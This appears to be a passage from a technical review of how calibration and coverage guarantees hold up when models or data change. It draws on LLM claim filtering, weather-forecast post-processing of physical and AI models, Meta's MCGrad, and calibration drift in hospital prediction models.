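All these guarantees define correctness by the calibration labels. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves using Google, because they had found many errors in the crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They counted subjective claims as correct. Cherian and colleagues needed labels for thousands of responses, so they counted a medical claim as correct if GPT-3.5 judged that a reference answer supported it. The reference answers may be wrong or incomplete, and language models had written some of them.

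Random labelling errors mostly make the filter too strict. If a correct, high-scoring claim is labelled false, that response needs a very high threshold to remove it. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims about images, tested this by flipping 15% of the calibration labels at random. The measured error rate fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, against a limit of 10%. *SCOPE* (2026), which calibrates language models that judge pairs of answers, found the same pattern. With 20% of the labels flipped, many of the judges abstained on almost every pair.

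*IntroConformal* acknowledges that systematic errors are more dangerous, because a judge that accepts plausible falsehoods makes the threshold too low. If such a judge passes 90% of filtered responses, but 8% of all filtered responses pass despite containing a false claim, only 82% are correct. In Mouzouni's programming test, GPT-4.1 as a judge approved 91.5% of the programs, but only about 65% passed their tests. More calibration examples would not correct this kind of error, but users can estimate it by having people check a random sample of the judge's labels, as Chen and colleagues did for GPT-5 nano.

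Automated judges are still attractive when models change often, because they can compare a new model's claims with the same reference documents without anyone labeling the claims by hand. The threshold depends on every other model in the process as well as the judge. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to write the responses, split them into claims, score the claims and merge the remaining ones, so an update to GPT-4 could change all four steps.

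### Prompts unlike the calibration set

Chen and colleagues found that the correctness guarantee no longer held when the kind of prompt changed or when distracting material was added. They conclude that the calibration data must closely match the conditions of use. This is hard to arrange for a general chatbot, whose users may ask about anything.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) adapt weighted conformal prediction to this problem in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. They represent each question's meaning with 384 numbers and estimate the weights from these numbers with a classifier, as Tibshirani and colleagues did. In ordinary weighting, a new question that looks very different from the calibration set can get such a large weight that its prediction set includes every answer. They replace the new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration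 set, which also gives all new questions the same threshold.

They tested the method on multiple-choice questions with six options, calibrating on one of 17 subjects and testing on another. This gave 272 pairs of subjects for each of 16 open models, with a coverage target of 90%. Without the correction, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and several models fell short on more than half of their pairs. The correction raised median coverage for all 16 models and left far fewer pairs with low coverage. Coverage rose most where it had been lowest, and the prediction sets grew only modestly.

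Even with the correction, coverage can still fall below 90%. The shortfall depends on how differently the model's scores behave on the two subjects, which the user cannot measure without new labels. The method also needs enough relevant calibration questions. The bounds proved by Lin and colleagues imply that an effective sample size of 81 is always enough for a finite threshold at a 90% target, while anything below 9 gives sets that contain every answer.

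Lin and colleagues leave free text to future work because it would need different scores and tests. A company that starts applying a claim filter to a new kind of prompt therefore still has to label some responses to those prompts.

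## Weather forecasting: the same corrections on physical and AI models

Weather services have statistically corrected the output of their forecasting models since the late 1960s, and have replaced those models many times. When a model changes, they usually refit the corrections to recent forecasts. The same procedures work on AI weather models, and they need refitting there too.

### From a corrected number to a corrected distribution

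A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and calculates from equations how conditions in each cell will change. Its forecasts have systematic errors, for example in a valley narrower than a cell. Model output statistics (MOS) corrects these errors by regression:

Y = a₀ + a₁X₁ + … + aₖXₖ

Here Y is the local weather, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature, and the X's are mostly outputs of the model. For rain, Y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so the equation gives an approximate probability, though it can fall below 0 or exceed 1.

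*Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service* (Dallavalle, 2020) dates the first operational MOS product to February 1969. It gave rain probabilities for the eastern United States. In January 1972, a version for the whole mainland replaced forecasts that meteorologists had made by judgement, and later that year Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry published the paper that defined the method.

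Glahn and Lowry wrote in 1968 that the model should change little while the examples are collected and still be essentially the same when the equations are used. They later suspected that model changes had caused some of the remaining bias in their temperature and snow forecasts. *What is MOS?*, a page from the US weather agency NOAA, still lists the need for new equations and a new sample among the method's limitations.

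An older method called perfect prog avoids this problem. It fits its equations to observations alone, then applies them to the model's forecasts as if those were perfect. The equations can stay the same when the model changes, but they cannot correct the model's own biases.

Weather services now run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The runs form an ensemble, and the spread between them indicates how uncertain the forecast is. In 2005, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, extended MOS to ensembles. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) turns m forecasts X₁ to X_m into a bell curve:

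N(a + b₁X₁ + … + b_mX_m, c + dS²)

The first term is the mean of the curve and the second is its variance. S² is the variance among the forecasts, so if d is above zero, the curve widens as the forecasts spread out. Suppose the ensemble averages 20°C with a variance of 2, and the fitted correction subtracts 1°C because the model runs too warm, with c = 1 and d = 1.5. The corrected forecast then has a mean of 19°C and a variance of 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4, which gives a 90% interval of 15.7°C to 22.3°C.

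The fit minimises the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score that adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as "above 18°C" and "above 19°C". Gneiting and colleagues tested EMOS on two-day forecasts from a five-member ensemble for the Pacific Northwest. The intervals should have contained the truth 66.7% of the time:

| Forecast | Temperature coverage | Average width | Pressure coverage | Average width |
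|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 28.7% | 2.6°C | 53.9% | 3.9 mb |
| Each member corrected for bias | 31.1% | 2.4°C | 40.7% | 2.8 mb |
| EMOS | 68.6% | 5.4°C | 65.9% | 4.7 mb |

Correcting only the bias made the pressure intervals worse because it pulled the ensemble members closer together without making them accurate enough to justify the narrower range. In later preliminary tests of several calibration methods, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) got the best results from EMOS for every variable it tried.

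Gneiting and colleagues refitted the coefficients for each forecast on the 40 most recent days with data. They had tested windows of 19 to 62 days on pressure forecasts. Errors fell sharply as the window grew to 30 days, stayed level until about 45, and then rose slowly, presumably because the model's biases vary with the season.

### When the physical model changes

A rolling window also adapts to a new model, but slowly. With a 40-day window and daily forecasts, half of the examples still come from the old model 20 days after the change. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020), a review written mainly by staff of European weather services, reports that corrected forecasts often get worse for a while after a model change.

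The ideal remedy is to run the new model on past dates, which is equivalent to rescoring a calibration set. These reforecasts take a lot of computing time that a service could otherwise use for a better model. *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (2019) proposes an alternative that needs less computing time, which is to calculate how a known change in the model's equations alters the regression coefficients. This method is not model-agnostic because it requires access to the equations.

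Services can also keep the old model's forecasts in the training data and add an input that identifies which model produced each forecast. *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (Primo, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) tested this at the German weather service, which replaced its regional model COSMO with ICON in February 2021. The neural networks correcting the gust forecasts had an extra input that switched from 0 to 1 at each major model change. Networks trained on data from March 2017 onwards did slightly better on ICON forecasts than networks trained on ICON data alone.

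In preliminary tests, EMOS did better when trained only on data since the last model update, about 19 months. An earlier study that Primo and colleagues cite found that EMOS did better with several years of data, including model changes, than with a short rolling window. Both results are plausible if a correction needs at least a full year of examples to learn the seasons. Rare events such as severe storms may need even longer records, even if those records mix several versions of the model.

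These studies did not isolate how much accuracy is lost by keeping old coefficients. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024), which compares corrections for German wind gusts, warns that those learned on earlier model versions may help less on the current one. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. They fitted EMOS to ECMWF's physical ensemble for 2018 and 2019 and applied it to forecasts for 2022, after ECMWF had upgraded the model several times. For temperatures three days ahead, the old coefficients still lowered the CRPS by 14%. Without a comparison with fresh coefficients, we can't tell how much of the benefit had been lost. Upgrades also tend to leave many of a model's errors in place, while switching to a different kind of model may not.

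### An existing correction system on an AI model

Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, tested a switch from a physical model to an AI model at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. The Bureau already used its IMPROVER system to correct two products of ECMWF's physical model, a single detailed forecast (HRES) and an ensemble (ENS). The researchers applied IMPROVER to AIFS, an ECMWF neural network that also produces a single forecast. They had to convert AIFS's output to a grid the software could read, but did not change IMPROVER's settings or processing steps.

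IMPROVER makes two main statistical corrections, both based on the previous 30 days. The first removes bias separately for each grid point and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). If three-day-ahead forecasts for a town have been 1.2 degrees too warm on average, it subtracts 1.2 degrees from the next one.

The second correction adjusts probabilities, such as the chance that the temperature will exceed 30°C. An ensemble gives this as the share of its members above 30°C. A single forecast of 29.5°C gives only "no", so IMPROVER first converts it into a number between 0 and 1 based on its distance from the threshold. It then sorts past forecasts into seven bins by probability, calculates the average forecast and the observed frequency in each, and joins these points with straight lines. Suppose forecasts in one bin averaged 55% and the event occurred 45% of the time, while forecasts in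 the next averaged 70% and the event occurred 65% of the time. A new forecast of 60% is a third of the way from 55% to 70%, so it is corrected to 52%, a third of the way from 45% to 65%.

IMPROVER fits this correction separately for each threshold and lead time but pools all the grid points, so 30 days can be enough. The bias correction, by contrast, has only about 30 past errors for each point.

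Trotta and colleagues checked forecasts of temperature, dew point (a measure of humidity) and wind speed at 569 weather stations over about 16 weeks, from April to July 2024. IMPROVER reduced the squared error of AIFS about as much as it did for the physical models. In some cases, correction extended accuracy by more than a day, so that, for example, a corrected forecast for five days ahead was as accurate as a raw one for four. After correction, the three models were similarly accurate for the first few days, but further ahead AIFS was clearly better than HRES for temperature and dew point.

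Some of the improvement came from adding local detail rather than from calibration. AIFS has a coarser grid than HRES, and IMPROVER adjusts temperatures for altitude and corrects bias against a much finer map of observed conditions. That map has its own biases relative to the weather stations, so some error remained. Bias also changed with lead time. Trotta and colleagues suggest this is because a ten-day forecast can only be corrected using outcomes at least ten days older than the weather it predicts.

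They also combined the models, choosing weights for each lead time on one half of the data and testing them on the other. Adding AIFS to the two physical products improved the blend significantly overall, even where AIFS alone was less accurate than one of them. A less accurate model can still help because models of different kinds make partly different errors. However, averaging calibrated probabilities generally makes them less well calibrated, as it does in ensembles of image classifiers. In a check at 12 hours ahead, the blended forecasts were about as reliable as the individual ones, and Trotta and colleagues expect recalibration to improve the blend.

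The settings, such as the 30-day window and the seven bins, therefore suited a new kind of model, at least in an Australian autumn and winter. IMPROVER calculated the fitted numbers from AIFS's own past forecasts, so those did not have to transfer between models.

### Online conformal correction of three AI models

IMPROVER and EMOS do not guarantee coverage. Asch and colleagues tried online conformal prediction, which widens intervals after a miss and narrows them after a hit, on three AI ensemble models. GenCast generates forecasts from random noise, AIFS-ENS is an ensemble version of AIFS, and NeuralGCM combines physical equations with learned components. They tested global forecasts of temperature and precipitation from 2022 to 2024, mostly five days ahead.

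A forecast for five days ahead cannot be checked the next day, so they changed the update to

c_{t+5} = c_{t+4} + η(err_t − α),

where, as before, c is the padding, η is the step size, and err is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. On Saturday, the system learns whether Monday's forecast was right. It takes Friday's padding, adjusts it for Monday's result and uses the new value for Saturday's forecast. The four forecasts from Tuesday to Friday are still waiting for their outcomes. If Monday's interval was much too narrow, theirs may be too, and the system cannot correct them any more.

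The experiments instead adjusted the error rate, as Gibbs and Candès do, and set the padding from the past year's errors. This lets one step size work in both mild and extreme climates.

Before correction, most of the models' intervals contained the truth too rarely. A few, such as NeuralGCM's precipitation intervals at targets below 90%, contained it too often. After correction, coverage averaged over the globe almost exactly matched the target, for a range of targets and for forecasts from 1 to 15 days ahead. The CRPS hardly changed, so the correction neither widened the intervals much nor made the forecasts much more accurate overall.

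Coverage came within 1 percentage point of the target within days and within 0.1 points in about a month. These figures must be averages over many places, because after 30 daily forecasts, coverage at a single place can only change in steps of 3.3 points, such as from 86.7% to 90%. The method also had a head start because it began with a full year of each model's errors, from 2021. A service that switched to a new model without reforecasts would not have that record.

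EMOS also improved calibration in most cases, but its coverage was further from the target. The comparison favoured the conformal method, which could draw on a year of errors, while EMOS used the latest 30 days. NeuralGCM made a forecast only every third day, so EMOS had to estimate four coefficients for temperature from about ten forecast dates. Asch and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned EMOS or the specialised systems that weather services use might be stronger competitors.

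### Extreme weather

The conformal correction worked less well on extremes, which Asch and colleagues defined as days with outcomes above the 95th percentile for that place and date. Average coverage on these days improved but remained too low, and the gain for precipitation was slight. The guarantee does not apply to subsets of days such as these, and adding the same padding at both ends cannot correct a forecast that errs mainly in one direction. Asch and colleagues suggest separate corrections for the upper and lower ends.

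However, even a perfectly calibrated forecast can have low coverage in this test, because the test selects days by their outcome. Suppose a forecaster knows only the local climate and always gives the range from the climate's 5th to 95th percentile. This range contains the truth on 90% of all days but on none of the extreme ones, because those are by definition the days when the truth lies above the range.

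Wessel and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the number of extremes that occurred with the number implied by the forecast probabilities. They studied temperatures over land in 2022 and counted any value above the 1979 to 2017 maximum as a record. The table shows results for forecasts made three days ahead. WeatherGen is the operational version of GenCast, and WeatherNext 2 is a newer AI model.

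| Forecast | Reduction in CRPS | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble, raw | – | 1.48 |
| Physical ensemble with EMOS | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen, uncorrected | 17% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2, uncorrected | 25% | 0.97 |

The raw physical ensemble predicted too few record temperatures. After correction with EMOS it predicted too many, probably because a bell curve gives very high temperatures too much probability. Replacing the physical model improved the forecasts more than correcting it did.

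These results seem to conflict with the poor raw coverage that Asch and colleagues found for GenCast. The conflict may come partly from the data each study treated as the truth. Asch and colleagues used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, while Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational estimate of current conditions. The two datasets contain 622,799 and 795,818 record temperatures for 2022, but share only 317,268. When Wessel and colleagues switched to ERA5, the operational AI models lost most of their advantage in mountainous regions. The Andes were also among the places where conformal correction helped GenCast most, so the correction may partly have compensated for a difference between datasets. At 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again forecast records better than the raw physical ensemble.

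### What prompt outcomes contribute

Weather is an unusually favourable field for these methods. Forecasters learn the outcome within hours or days and can score every model against the same observation. They also get many outcomes at once. Gneiting and colleagues had about 550 temperature observations per day, although nearby stations often share the same weather, so these provide less information than 550 independent observations would. Weather observations are widely available, so outsiders can check the forecasts too.

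The proof by Asch and colleagues shows how much delay matters. If the outcome arrives τ steps after the forecast, the share of misses over T forecasts differs from α by at most (B + τη)/(ηT), where B is the largest padding that could be needed. The delay therefore adds τ/T to the bound, whatever the step size. For 1,000 daily forecasts with a 90% target, B = 10 degrees and η = 0.5 degrees, this gives:

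| Delay before the outcome is known | Largest possible shortfall | Guaranteed share of hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.1 points | 87.9% |
| 5 days | 2.5 points | 87.5% |
| 30 days | 5.0 points | 85.0% |
| 1 year | 38.5 points | 51.5% |

These are worst cases, but they show why a correction's success on five-day forecasts is weak evidence that it would work for a lender who must wait a year to see whether borrowers repay. The lender can still run a new model on old loans with known outcomes and refit the correction. But those loans are at least a year old, and the economy may have changed since.

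A forecast also does not change the weather, and the outcome is known whatever anyone decides. A lender, by contrast, never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its calibration set contains only people accepted under its earlier model. A new model that accepts different people will be used on cases without labels, and refitting more often does not supply the missing labels.

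Weather services refit so often that their record also contains little evidence on how long a correction keeps working without refitting. IMPROVER's success with AIFS depended on 30 days of AIFS forecasts with known outcomes, so it does not show that a company could fit a correction once, replace its model and keep using the same correction.

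## Use on an online platform and tests on hospital data

Meta tested its multicalibration method, MCGrad, on 147 production models, and it improved most of them. Hospitals have fewer labelled examples for fitting such corrections, and their models can lose calibration while still ranking patients well.

### How MCGrad works

The original multicalibration algorithm needs a list of the groups to calibrate. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, report that many engineers at Meta struggled to write one. MCGrad needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It finds the groups with boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects errors left by the earlier ones:

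1. Set aside some of the labelled examples for validation, and turn the model's probabilities into logits.
2. Fit boosted trees that receive the features and the current probability, and add their output to the logit.
3. Multiply the new logit by one fitted number, usually very close to 1.
4. Calculate the log loss on the validation examples. If it fell, return to step 2 with the new probabilities. If it didn't, drop the last round.
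5. Refit the remaining rounds on all the labelled examples.

Because the current probability is one of the inputs, a tree can pick out, for example, users under 25 in Brazil with a predicted click rate of 20% to 30%. If 35% of them click, the trees raise their probabilities. This moves some users into a different probability range, where new errors can appear, so one round is often not enough. On four large datasets from a US census survey, MCGrad ran for 20 to 35 rounds. If the first round raises the validation loss, MCGrad leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

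Another safeguard stops the trees from forming groups with too little information. The sum of p(1 − p) over the cases in a group must be at least 20. That takes 80 cases with probabilities of 50%, or about 2,000 cases with probabilities of 1%.

MCGrad is also fast enough for live use. In a test with 1,000 groups, it added about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the original algorithm.

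### Results at Meta

Meta tested MCGrad on 27 models in Looper, a system that A/B tests each new version of a model against the current one on live traffic. All were boosted trees that predicted yes-or-no outcomes and already used Platt scaling. For 24 of them, the version with MCGrad did significantly better and went into production.

Some of this gain came from better ranking rather than better calibration. MCGrad uses the features, so it can reorder cases and change the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above the rest. Platt scaling keeps cases in the same order, so it cannot change this area. MCGrad raised the area for 24 of the 27 models, in one case from 0.18 to 0.24, while that model's Brier score fell by only 0.45%. MCGrad therefore acts partly as further training. The A/B tests compared it with the existing models, not with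 models that had received the same extra training, so they don't show how much of the gain came from calibration within groups.

On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared stored results with and without MCGrad in two periods. A minus sign is an improvement:

| Measure | First period, 120 models | Second period, 65 models |
|---|---|---|
| Models with lower log loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Models with lower ECE | 86.0% | 86% |
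| Median change in log loss | −1.4% | −0.9% |
| Median change in ECE | −54% | −58% |
| Change in log loss, 90th percentile | +0.02% | +1.75% |
| Change in ECE, 90th percentile | +7.6% | +26.2% |

The median ECE fell by more than half but the log loss by only about 1%, which suggests that calibration error had been a small part of these models' loss. The comparison was with uncorrected outputs, so Platt scaling might have achieved some of the same improvement.

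Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the worst results and attributed most of them to engineers' mistakes, such as taking the training and test data from different populations. But the population can also change after a model is deployed, without anyone making a mistake. The stopping rule prevents harm only on data that resemble the validation examples, and Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad can make predictions worse after some kinds of shift.

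### A company's report on its own models

The A/B tests are good evidence that MCGrad helped Meta, because both versions of each model served live traffic and Meta used the results to choose which one to keep. But outsiders cannot repeat the tests. The paper does not say what the models predict, and Meta had kept enough data to give exact before-and-after figures for only four of the 27 models. Meta also developed the method, and its employees wrote most of the paper.

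The mix of base models is only partly known. Engineers on the second platform choose their own model designs, and the paper gives no breakdown, so its results don't show whether MCGrad works as well on neural networks as on boosted trees.

Outsiders can check the public code and the tests on 11 public datasets. In those tests, using MCGrad to correct a logistic regression reduced a measure of the worst miscalibration in any group by an average of 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. Isotonic regression was slightly better at overall calibration. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), a study of a related method, found a trade-off between overall accuracy and calibration, so although Meta usually improved both, other users may not.

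Tax and colleagues chose MCGrad's settings, such as the depth of the trees, on 35 internal datasets and then used the same settings for all 147 models in Meta's deployment. They fitted the trees separately for each model.

### Drift in hospital models

Even an unchanged model can become badly calibrated if its patients or their care change. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Sharon Davis and colleagues trained seven types of model to predict sudden kidney damage during a hospital stay, using 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. They then tested the models on admissions from the next nine years. All seven still ranked patients well, but all came to overestimate the risk. The error kept growing for the regression models but stayed small for the random forest and the neural network.

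The overestimates were closely linked to changes in how often kidney damage occurred. If 10% of patients have a condition when a hospital trains a model, and the rate later falls to 7%, a model that still predicts 10% on average overestimates the risk by 3 percentage points. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) also studied deaths within 30 days of admission. For that outcome, a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest, so regression models do not always drift more.

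*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. The organisation did not change the systems during the study. The table compares their results before deployment with those from the seventh month onwards. AUROC measures how well each system ranks patients, and a calibration slope below 1 means the system's probabilities are too extreme.

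| System | AUROC before | AUROC after | Slope before | Slope after | Delay before the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 7–30 days |

Calibration usually worsened before AUROC did. In the first six months, the ward system's calibration slope fell to 0.88, while its AUROC barely moved, from 0.82 to 0.81. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs and data delays than with changes in patient demographics, though four systems are too few to establish the cause.

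### Recalibrating after drift

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tested automatic recalibration on 1.7 million VA operations. They trained random forests on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then followed the models until 2023. A program updated a calibration curve as outcomes arrived. When the error grew, it selected a window of recent cases and used it to choose among no change, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, or a more flexible curve.

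The program recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The updates were unevenly spaced, and four of the 12 came in 2020, during the pandemic. Recalibration kept all three models well calibrated overall, but it did not always help subgroups equally. Without updates, the pneumonia model became less well calibrated for men and stayed about the same for women, which narrowed the gap between them. The updates helped men more, so the gap in later years was wider than it would have been without them. Men had 91% of the operations, so they dominated the data for each update.

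How flexible an update should be depends on how many new labels are available. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) fitted a score to a 2015 survey of US school students and updated it for four later surveys. About 10% of the students reported an attempt, so 250 new labels included only about 25 attempts. Refitting the whole score on 250 labels lowered the AUROC by about 0.04, and adjusting only the intercept did better in all 50 repetitions. With 1,000 labels, the score with the adjusted intercept met a preset calibration standard in 76% to 88% of repetitions, and with 2,000 labels it did so in 92% to 100%.

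These data came from surveys, not hospital records. The score's slope must have stayed close to 1, because the standard required a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 and a new intercept cannot change the slope. A new intercept would not be enough for a model whose slope had fallen to 0.7, like two of those Kopanitsa studied.

Recalibration can also go wrong if the model's own alerts change the outcomes. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of deteriorating for each of 100 patients, and the alerts lead to treatment that halves the risk. Only 20 deteriorate, so the model appears to overestimate. If the hospital recalibrates the prediction to 20% and sends alerts only above 30%, similar patients will no longer get the treatment that protected them.

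### A coverage guarantee at another hospital

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* tested whether conformal prediction sets for chronic kidney disease still worked on patients from another hospital. The study trained five models on records from a hospital in India, where 250 of the 400 patients had the disease. It used 60 of the patients for calibration and 61 for testing. The second test used 97 patients from Boston, of whom 23 had the disease. The coverage target was 90%:

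| Model | Coverage, India | Coverage, Boston | Average labels per set, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23.7% | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20.6% | 0.80 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 96.7% | 22.7% | 0.47 |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 21.6% | 0.94 |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24.7% | 0.99 |

Four of the five models met the target on the Indian patients, and logistic regression fell short. Chance is a plausible explanation, because with so few patients, observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 5 points. The study attributes the shortfall to logistic regression's badly calibrated probabilities, but the coverage theorem holds for badly calibrated models too.

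All five models failed on the Boston patients. Logistic regression gave every patient exactly one label, and its coverage equals the share of patients with the disease, 23 out of 97, so it probably labelled everyone as having the disease. XGBoost gave more than half of the patients an empty set, which can never contain the true label. Its threshold was probably very strict because the models had separated the Indian patients perfectly.

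The Boston data come from a 100-patient demonstration set meant for testing software. Seven of the models' 24 inputs were missing, and the study filled them in with typical values from India. It presents the result as a stress test, not an estimate of how such models would perform in deployment. The sample is small, but sampling error cannot explain a gap of more than 65 points.

Changing the model would not have restored the guarantee, because the Indian and Boston patients would still not have been exchangeable. A sixth model calibrated on the same 60 Indian patients would have 90% coverage for patients like them, but no guaranteed coverage for the Boston patients. Weighting the Indian patients would not reliably fix this either, because the missing inputs and different definitions of the disease could change how the inputs relate to the outcome.

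The Boston hospital would need to calibrate on its own labelled patients. That would restore coverage, but the sets would carry little information, because all five models ranked the Boston patients about as well as chance. A model with no useful information could label everyone healthy and be right for 76% of them. To reach 90% coverage, it would have to add the second label for about 58% of patients. More informative sets would require a better model or the missing measurements.

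### Monitoring on a platform and in a hospital

Meta's MCGrad models make more than a million predictions per second, and outcomes evidently arrive fast enough for A/B tests. Meta can therefore test a new correction on live traffic before adopting it, and it has enough data to look for errors in groups that nobody specified in advance.

Hospitals wait longer for data than online platforms do, and their groups are much smaller. Women had about 3,700 operations per quarter in the whole VA system between 2014 and 2023. If about 1% of patients die, the death rate in a group of that size has a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, so one quarter's data cannot reliably distinguish a true risk of 1.0% from one of 1.3%. A single hospital would need years of data to check calibration for women, and even more for smaller groups.

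Overall calibration is easier to monitor. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) sorts patients into risk groups and keeps four running sums for each, including the observed and expected numbers of events. In simulations with ten groups, the test detected a slope of 0.8 in 99% of cases after 2,000 patients. A hospital with 200 suitable patients a month would need ten months to reach 2,000, plus the wait for the last outcomes.

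*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) uses a control chart that can react to each outcome as it arrives. The chart compares the hypothesis that the forecasts are right with the hypothesis that they are wrong in a specified way. For example, if the alternative is that the true odds are twice as high as forecast, a forecast of 20% should be 33%. An event after that forecast adds ln(0.33/0.20) = 0.51 to a running total, and a non-event subtracts 0.18. The total cannot fall below zero, and the chart raises an alarm when the total passes a preset limit.

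Before outcomes are known, a hospital can monitor missing inputs and late data, as Kopanitsa recommends. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a method that estimates calibration from patterns in new patients' data, such as their average risk score. These signals are available early, but they can miss a change in outcomes that doesn't affect the inputs, such as one caused by a better treatment.

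Fitting a new model's correction on past patients avoids waiting for new outcomes. But if alerts from the old model influenced those patients' treatment, their outcomes partly reflect the old model, and the correction may not suit patients treated under the new one.
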